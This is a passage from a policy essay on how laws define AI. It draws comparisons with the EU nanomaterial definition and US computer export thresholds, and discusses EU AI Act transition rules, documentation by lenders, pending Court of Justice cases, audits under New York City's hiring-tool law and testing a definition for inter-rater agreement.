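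The Commission had promised to review its 2011 definition of nanomaterial by December 2014. The review started in 2013 and, according to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), ended in 2021. The new definition came out seven and a half years after the deadline. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, reported that several laws still relied on the 2011 definition, including REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals.

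The 2022 definition of a nanomaterial kept the 50 percent threshold but removed a clause that had allowed lower thresholds in special cases, because the Commission wanted a material to have the same status under every law. Environmental and other non-governmental groups objected, and the French health and safety agency ANSES called the new definition too restrictive. The Commission replied to such concerns that regulators can still act on a material that falls outside the definition. The EU's food safety authority, for instance, already asks companies for information about smaller shares of nanoparticles. The definition was easier to keep stable because regulators could set duties separately from it.

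EU food law shows that a power to update a definition quickly is of little use if the institutions disagree about what it should cover. The Commission cannot update the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act by delegated act, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015) requires it to adapt the definition of "engineered nanomaterials" to scientific progress in that way. The European Parliament's *Provision of food information to consumers* records that Parliament had already vetoed a new definition under an earlier food law in March 2014, by 402 votes to 258. Parliament vetoed another in April 2024, by 388 votes to 188 according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)* (2024).

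The comparison with AI has limits. A powder has a particle size distribution however well it is measured, so better instruments should bring laboratories' results closer together. The Joint Research Centre has helped by producing reference samples that laboratories can use to check their methods. Software has no comparable quantity of inference. Poretschkin and Naeven's scale of how far data shape a system is a step towards such a measure, but the AI Act doesn't use it. Article 3(1) also applies directly, whereas the nanomaterial definition was a recommendation that had legal force only where another law adopted it.

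### Export controls on computers

American export controls are a closer precedent for compute thresholds. For years the United States required licences to export powerful computers to certain countries, and measured their power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* states that a January 1996 policy raised the licensing threshold from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, and that most exports below the threshold needed no licence.

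Faster computers soon made that level obsolete. In August 2000 the President set the threshold for countries such as Russia and China at 28,000 MTOPS, effective immediately, as GAO reported. By the end of 2001 it was 85,000, and in January 2002 the President announced a rise to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The new threshold would be almost seven times the one set 17 months earlier.

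The government later replaced the measure itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into effect a December 2005 international agreement to stop using MTOPS. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted floating-point operations in weighted trillions per second. Exporters had to recalculate their machines' performance.

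The President could change thresholds quickly by setting new ones and notifying Congress, without waiting for a new statute. But the justifications were often weak. Congress required a justification that considered national security, and GAO concluded in 2002 that the latest increase needed more thorough analysis. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the President had not fully met the legal requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reports that critics made the same complaint about several earlier changes.

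These controls show that a government can update a numerical threshold often, provided it accepts that the measure may become outdated as well as the number. They also show that quick updates aren't necessarily well justified.

For AI, though, the threshold may have to move in the opposite direction. The American limits rose because ordinary computers became more powerful, and each increase freed exporters from a duty. A legislature might raise the threshold in an AI law to avoid covering ordinary models, but it would have to lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. Lowering it would impose duties on companies the law had not covered before, and they need more warning than companies whose duties end.

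A lender with a regression scorecard has to find out whether the scorecard is AI, whereas exporters did not have to decide whether their product was a computer.

### Should a definition name technologies?

Some of this updating would be unnecessary if the original wording didn't depend on particular technologies. Supporters of technology-neutral wording argue that it covers inventions nobody foresaw and treats products with the same risks alike. A law that names neural networks gives companies a reason to switch to another technique, even if their products are no safer.

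The nanomaterial definition supports this view. In 2011 the Commission had to add three carbon materials by name because some of their dimensions were below one nanometre. In 2022 it replaced the names with a general rule on very thin fibres and plates. The new rule also covers similar materials made from other elements, so the Commission doesn't need to add each new one by name.

Opponents can reply that neutral wording moves the updating from legislators to officials and judges, who have to decide whether a general word covers a new technique, often after companies have started using it. Legislators also can't weigh the costs and benefits of regulating something that doesn't exist yet, so they may impose duties designed for one technology on another that they don't suit.

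A definition that names no technique, such as Article 3(1), can also treat similar products differently. Under one reading, the article covers only one of Poretschkin and Naeven's two credit scorecards, although they perform almost equally well.

The argument for neutrality is strongest when the general wording includes a test people can apply to unfamiliar cases. The new rule on nanomaterials does not need to name specific materials, because a laboratory can measure the thickness of a fibre made from any element. The word "infers" is just as neutral, but it does not give people anything comparable to measure.

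A legislature could combine the two approaches by keeping a neutral definition and adding a list of techniques that always or never count as AI. The Commission could update the list by delegated act, and the neutral definition would still apply to anything not on it. A bank could look up whether logistic regression counts as AI, and a developer with a new technique couldn't escape the law just because the list was out of date. The vetoes in food law suggest that the most disputed techniques would be the hardest to put on the list.

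### Fair notice and systems already on the market

An adaptable definition protects people from new risks, but under the EU principle of legal certainty, companies must be able to know their duties before they can be fined for breaching them. The principle also generally prevents legislators from applying new duties to past conduct.

Retroactive changes matter much less when they relax a rule. On 8 March 2002, the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) published a rule that raised the computer threshold to 190,000 MTOPS and let exporters use the higher limit from 3 March. If the bureau had instead lowered the limit retroactively, companies could have broken the rule before it was published.

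Amendments and delegated acts can avoid this problem by setting a start date. The AI Act's new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent, for example, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and applies from 2 December. That gave companies a little over four months to add safeguards or withdraw their products.

The same amendments also show that notice can come too late. The main duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the law that postponed them took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. Companies had known about the proposal since November 2025 but couldn't rely on it. The EU had good reason to postpone, since technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. But because the decision came so late, a cautious company may have paid to meet the original deadline while a competitor that counted on the delay saved its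 money.

The Act's transition rule exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. According to the EU's recitals to the 2026 amendments, a system counts as already on the market from the date its provider first sold or put into service one unit of the same "type and model", so later units of an unchanged design are exempt too. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

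This protects companies that designed a product under the old rules, but leaves people affected by the product less protected. Two lenders might use identical scoring software from different providers, one of which launched it in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Only the later release would have to meet the new requirements, although an unfair refusal harms an applicant equally in both cases. Providers also have a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid redesigning them afterwards. For software that changes every week, they will have to judge when many small updates add up to a significant change of design.

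The transition rule doesn't help when only the interpretation of the definition changes. Suppose a lender launches a regression scorecard in 2028 and reasonably interprets the Commission's guidelines to mean that the scorecard isn't AI. In 2031 the Court of Justice holds that regression counts as inference. Because the Court normally explains what a provision has meant since it first applied, the lender would have been in breach for three years, even though neither the law's text nor the lender's software had changed. The exemption for older systems wouldn't apply, since the scorecard came out after December 2027.

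The Court can limit a ruling's retroactive effect, but does so only in exceptional cases. Authorities can be more lenient, because when they set a fine they must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. The lender might therefore pay little or nothing for its mistake, but it would still have to make the scorecard comply with the Act or stop using it.

A delegated act could create a similar problem. If the Commission added tenant screening to the high-risk list in 2029, the existing exemption would cover screening systems launched before December 2027 but not those launched in 2028. The Commission could give their providers time to adapt by delaying the start date, though neither Article 97 nor the transition rule requires it to.

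## How companies and authorities apply a definition

A company decides from its own records whether its software is an AI system, and years later an authority or a judge may decide again from whatever records are left. This is hard with a credit scorecard, because the finished table doesn't show where the points came from.

Suppose a lender in the EU hires a consultant to build a credit scorecard and starts using it under its own name in March 2028. The EU AI Act's duties for credit scoring will apply by then. If the scorecard is an AI system, the lender counts as its provider and owes most of those duties. Of the seven elements of the definition in Article 3(1), only inference is in doubt.

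### From the first check to an authority's request

The lender starts with an inventory of its software. If it asks staff which of their tools use AI, they may well leave out the scorecard, which they think of as a table. It would do better to ask whether anyone used data to set the numbers or rules in each tool. Even then, the people who use a tool often don't know how it was built.

Public bodies have the same difficulty. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), state auditors found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. But, as with the federal inventories, the total can rise because agencies report their tools better as well as because they use more AI.

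Next, the lender should write down why it thinks the scorecard is or isn't AI. A provider that accepts that its system is AI with a use on the high-risk list, but claims an exemption, must document that assessment and show it to an authority on request. Oddly, the Act doesn't require a provider to write anything if it thinks its software isn't AI. A careful lender will write a memo anyway, because authorities consider negligence when they set fines.

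The memo is only useful if it records how the consultant made the scorecard. For example, it could say that the consultant chose the income bands by hand and fitted the points to 40,000 past loans by logistic regression. That would establish the facts and leave only the legal question of whether fitting a regression counts as inference. Writing that the scorecard "uses traditional statistics and is fully transparent" would not help, because neither age nor transparency is part of the definition.

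The lender has to get those facts from the consultant. If the consultant only states that "this product is not an AI system under Article 3(1)", the lender has a legal opinion from a party with a commercial interest in the answer. It would be more useful for the consultant to list which numbers came from data, name the dataset and the software, and state who keeps copies. The lender can require this in the contract, along with a duty to hand over the records if an authority asks. The Act requires a written agreement of roughly this kind between the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers, but a lender that believes its scorecard isn't AI will assume the requirement doesn't apply.

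Many buyers never see such records. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, notes that employers who lease the software and the auditors they hire typically lack access to its inner workings and training data.

Suppose the lender turns down an applicant, who complains to the authority that enforces the Act. The Act gives authorities access to the technical documents and training data of high-risk AI systems, and to the source code if they need it and other checks have not been enough. But the authority doesn't yet know whether the scorecard is a high-risk AI system, and the lender could refuse access on the ground that it isn't.

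Authorities can often start an inquiry with powers from outside the AI Act. A bank's financial supervisor normally enforces the Act against it, and that supervisor can usually use banking law to ask how the bank scores borrowers. The EU's general rules on product checks also let authorities demand documents. An authority that has to rely on the AI Act's own powers would find it harder to get started.

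### When the records are missing

The source code of a scorecard is little help in deciding whether the program is AI. It shows that the program looks up an applicant's income and adds some points, but not whether a person chose those points or software learned them from data. For a neural network, the file of weights is usually enough to decide, because nobody writes thousands of weights by hand.

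| Evidence | Points written by hand | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and settings of the running program | A table of points | A table of points | Weights that only training could produce |
| Training script and data | None exist | Show that data set the points | Confirm what the weights already show |
| Dated drafts and minutes | Show who chose the points | Show which choices people made | Add little |

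Missing training records therefore matter most for the simplest systems, which are also the ones whose status is in dispute.

If the consultant has gone out of business and the lender has deleted the data, an authority could still try to work out how the scorecard's points were chosen. It could fit a regression to the lender's records of past borrowers and compare the result with the scorecard. If the points match closely in every band, a computer probably chose them. A poor match would show much less, because the consultant may have used other data or rounded the results. The authority could also question the consultant's former staff or check old invoices for terms such as "model training".

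If the evidence doesn't show whether a system is AI, the result depends on who has to prove it, and the AI Act has no special rule on this. Under general legal principles, an authority that imposes a fine has to prove the breach, including that the Act covers the system. Someone who sues usually has to prove the facts behind the claim. The lender would probably win both disputes if nobody could show where its points came from, so it has little reason to keep records that might count against it.

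A legislature could reverse this by presuming that data shaped a credit score unless the lender shows otherwise. The EU considered a related rule in its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, as Parsa, a Brussels lawyer, notes in a commentary.

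The EU's new product liability directive lets courts presume a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. SUD.UA's *AI or Application Error Will Be Considered a Defect* explains that the directive treats software, digital services and AI systems like traditional goods, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the product is AI. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers harm such as injury, property damage and lost data, but not a refused loan.

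The rejected applicant might do better under the GDPR. Recent ECL (2025), a blog on European consumer law, describes how a phone company refused CK, an Austrian customer, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although CK's credit score was good. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the assessment, and nobody had to establish whether the credit check was AI. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

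### What the courts have decided

No EU court appears to have ruled yet on what counts as an AI system under Article 3(1). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) identifies two requests to the Court of Justice as the first cases to rely directly on the Act's main provisions. Both come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria.

The earlier case, Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24), is about unpaid phone bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) explains that the phone company sued a customer, who objected to how it automatically calculated fees. The customer relied on Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems.

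The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the 17 questions the Bulgarian court sent in November 2024. Seven of them cite the AI Act. One is whether a court can demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm" from the company. Most of the others concern ordinary consumer law, such as whether the company can base its compensation on the standard monthly fee when the customer had agreed to a lower promotional one.

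None of the 17 questions is about whether the billing software is an AI system. It may well not be one, because software that multiplies minutes by a tariff follows rules that people wrote. Phone billing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 86 probably wouldn't apply even if the software were AI. The Court of Justice could therefore deal with the whole case without interpreting Article 3(1).

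The Bulgarian court sent a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected it that December as manifestly inadmissible, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). The Bulgarian court hadn't sufficiently explained why it needed the answers or how the EU rules related to Bulgarian law. That order doesn't decide the original request. In May 2026 Smith described the original request as still pending but unable to succeed yet on Article 86, and there is no sign since then of a judgment answering its 17 questions.

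The other case, C-245/25, concerns the definition more directly. In a dispute between two insurers, a court-appointed expert used software to prepare a report on which the court would base its decision. The court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert in this way. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

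Commentators disagree about what this software does. EU Law Radar says it does actuarial arithmetic, while MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes a program that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. A simulator might calculate the cars' paths from equations that people wrote or estimate them from records of past crashes. Only the second kind would clearly infer in the Act's sense, and it is unclear from the published questions which kind this is. The questions also treat "automated outcomes" and AI as alternatives, so an unqualified yes from the Court of Justice could extend the Act to much ordinary software.

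The Court of Justice can avoid this problem too. The relevant entry on the high-risk list covers AI used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar points out that an expert is not a judicial authority, so read literally, the entry does not cover an expert's use of the software. It also suggests a broader approach, based on the SCHUFA ruling about credit scores, that would depend on how heavily the court relies on the software's output. Under either approach, the Court of Justice could decide the case based on the software's role without settling whether it is AI.

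### Reasons to relabel a product

Companies have reason to call a product AI when they talk to customers and investors, and to deny it when they talk to regulators.

Some companies have exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in machine learning to choose investments, although it had never developed that ability. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC didn't need a definition of AI to bring this case, because it only had to compare what the company did with what it had advertised.

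It is harder to find a company that demonstrably tried to escape an AI law by denying that it used AI. The closest case is SCHUFA, which disputed its role in a decision rather than whether its software was AI. Mondaq reports that SCHUFA said it had only supplied a probability value, and that its customer had made the decision to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice didn't accept that this put SCHUFA outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

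The lack of cases doesn't show that false denials that a system is AI are rare. The EU's heaviest duties haven't taken effect, so companies have had little to avoid. A successful denial also leaves no public record, because the company doesn't register, publish or report anything.

If a company advertises "AI-powered lending" but tells its supervisor that it doesn't use AI, the advertisement gives the supervisor good reason to investigate. It is still poor evidence of how the software works, because such claims can be false, as Delphia's case shows.

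### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether a narrow definition covers them. The law regulates "automated employment decision tools". CIO Dive quotes the start of its definition: "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must also produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

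In April 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule that narrowed this definition. Under the rule, a computer must at least partly identify the inputs, and how important each one is, to make predictions or classifications more accurate. This requirement is much clearer than "infers". A computer that fits a regression does this, so a hiring score based on regression would meet that part of the definition.

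The rule is also narrow about the tool's role. According to *Null Compliance*, software substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on the output, with no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions that people or other factors have led to

Suppose two employers lease the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and references 30 percent each. The second gives the interview 40 percent, and the score and references 30 percent each. The law covers only the first employer's use of the program, even if the same people apply to both. An outsider can't see the weights, and an employer can change them in an afternoon.

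Employers' lawyers noticed this quickly. *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that companies can properly treat themselves as outside the law if human managers play the predominant role. Proposed state laws would have closed this gap.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties for a covered employer. The employer must have an independent auditor audit the tool every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

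#### What 18 audits can show

The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. About five months later, 155 students looked at the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. *Null Compliance* reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5 and 3 percent. Many of the employers may not have been hiring in the city at the time, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* shows that only 14 of the 267 with open jobs within the law's reach had published an audit.

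The study uses the term "null compliance" for the 95 percent of employers without a visible audit, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether they are breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have done the audit and kept it private, or published it somewhere the students didn't look. Employers with no visible notice may have emailed it to candidates.

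The problem is that there are two unknowns and only one observation:

published audits = employers checked × share the law covers × share of covered employers that publish

The students knew that 18 of 391 employers had published an audit, but they didn't know how many the law covered. If every published audit came from a covered employer, very different situations would produce the same result:

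| Employers the law covers | Share of them that published an audit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 300 | 6% |

The first row describes a law that covers few employers, most of whom obey it, and the last row describes a law that most employers ignore. *Null Compliance* cites surveys in which the use of hiring software is widespread and growing, which makes the first row less likely. But the law covers only companies that give the software's output enough weight. The number of covered employers may also have fallen after the law passed, since Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using these tools.

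Employers have reasons not to publish their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. An audit that reveals unequal treatment could lead to a discrimination claim that costs much more. In nearly all the published audits, the less-selected groups were selected at more than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group. American regulators start to suspect discrimination below that level. These results may mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results kept them private.

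#### The State Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller's auditors later checked the city's enforcement. The audit period was July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" in their December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper.

The city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors then examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The gap suggests that the city's checks were poor. It doesn't show how many of the companies broke the law, because one company could account for several instances and the auditors called them only "potential".

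The auditors faced the same problem as the students. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the Comptroller's newsletter, reports that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. The department had also relied on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about. DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, says the department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

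In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A more direct remedy would be to require every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement saying whether it considers itself covered and how much weight it gives the score. Officials could then distinguish employers that claim to be outside the law from those that have ignored it, and check a sample of the claims.

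### Testing a definition before adopting it

A legislature could discover some of these problems before it passes a law by asking people to apply the draft definition to real products. Suppose two assessors independently sort 200 systems:

| | Second assessor: AI | Second assessor: not AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: AI | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| First assessor: not AI | 20 | 100 | 120 |
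| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

They agree on 160 of the 200 systems, or 80 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each assessor calls 40 percent of the systems AI, so if they chose at random at that rate, both would say AI for 16 percent of the systems (0.4 × 0.4) and both would say not AI for 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 52 percent, and Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier for patent examiners and students, is:

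κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

This is roughly midway between the examiners' 0.28 and the students' 0.81. With only 200 systems, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.70. A legislature choosing between two similar drafts would need a larger sample, or would have to look closely at the systems on which the drafts give different results.

For a company, the 80 percent figure overstates how reliably the assessors agree. If one assessor has called its product AI, the chance that the other agrees is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. The overall figure is higher because it includes the 100 systems that both assessors consider ordinary software, and agreement on those is of little use to a company with a borderline product.

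Kappa also depends on which systems are in the sample. Suppose the assessors agree that 10 systems are AI and 150 are not, and disagree on the other 40, with each calling a different 20 of them AI, as before. They still agree on 80 percent, but kappa falls to about 0.22 because chance would now produce agreement on 74.5 percent. The legislature should therefore publish the whole table as well as the kappa, and choose a sample that resembles the market, with a separate set of borderline systems.

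The table would also show whether one assessor is stricter. If the first assessor alone had called all 40 disputed systems AI, agreement would still be 80 percent and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.60. But the two would then disagree consistently, which a clearer instruction might fix. An even split suggests that the wording itself is unclear.

Two assessors are too few for a reliable test, since they might share the same training or make the same mistake. A better test would include engineers, company lawyers, officials and judges, and ask each of them which words in the definition they based their answer on. Georgetown's experiment on classifying AI systems shows that a larger test is feasible.

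The legislature could also test whether a definition stays clear over time. It could give a panel an old definition, such as the OECD's from 2019, and ask its members which products from 2018 and from 2026 fit it. If they agreed about the older products but not the newer ones, similar wording would probably also become less clear over time. The test wouldn't cover products that don't exist yet, and the members' knowledge of recent AI might affect how they read the old definition.

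High agreement wouldn't show that a definition suits the law's purpose. To check that, the legislature would have to judge separately which of the 200 systems can cause the harm it wants to prevent.

The assessors also have no stake in the answer. A company's lawyer reading the same definition knows that a "yes" may cost the client a great deal of money, and New York's employers could choose how much weight to give a score. A legislature could imitate this incentive by asking half of the panel to find a defensible argument that each product is not covered. It could also withhold the training records for some systems, since an authority may never see them. Even then, the test can't predict how a court will read the definition, and a court could disagree with two assessors who had agreed on all 200 systems.
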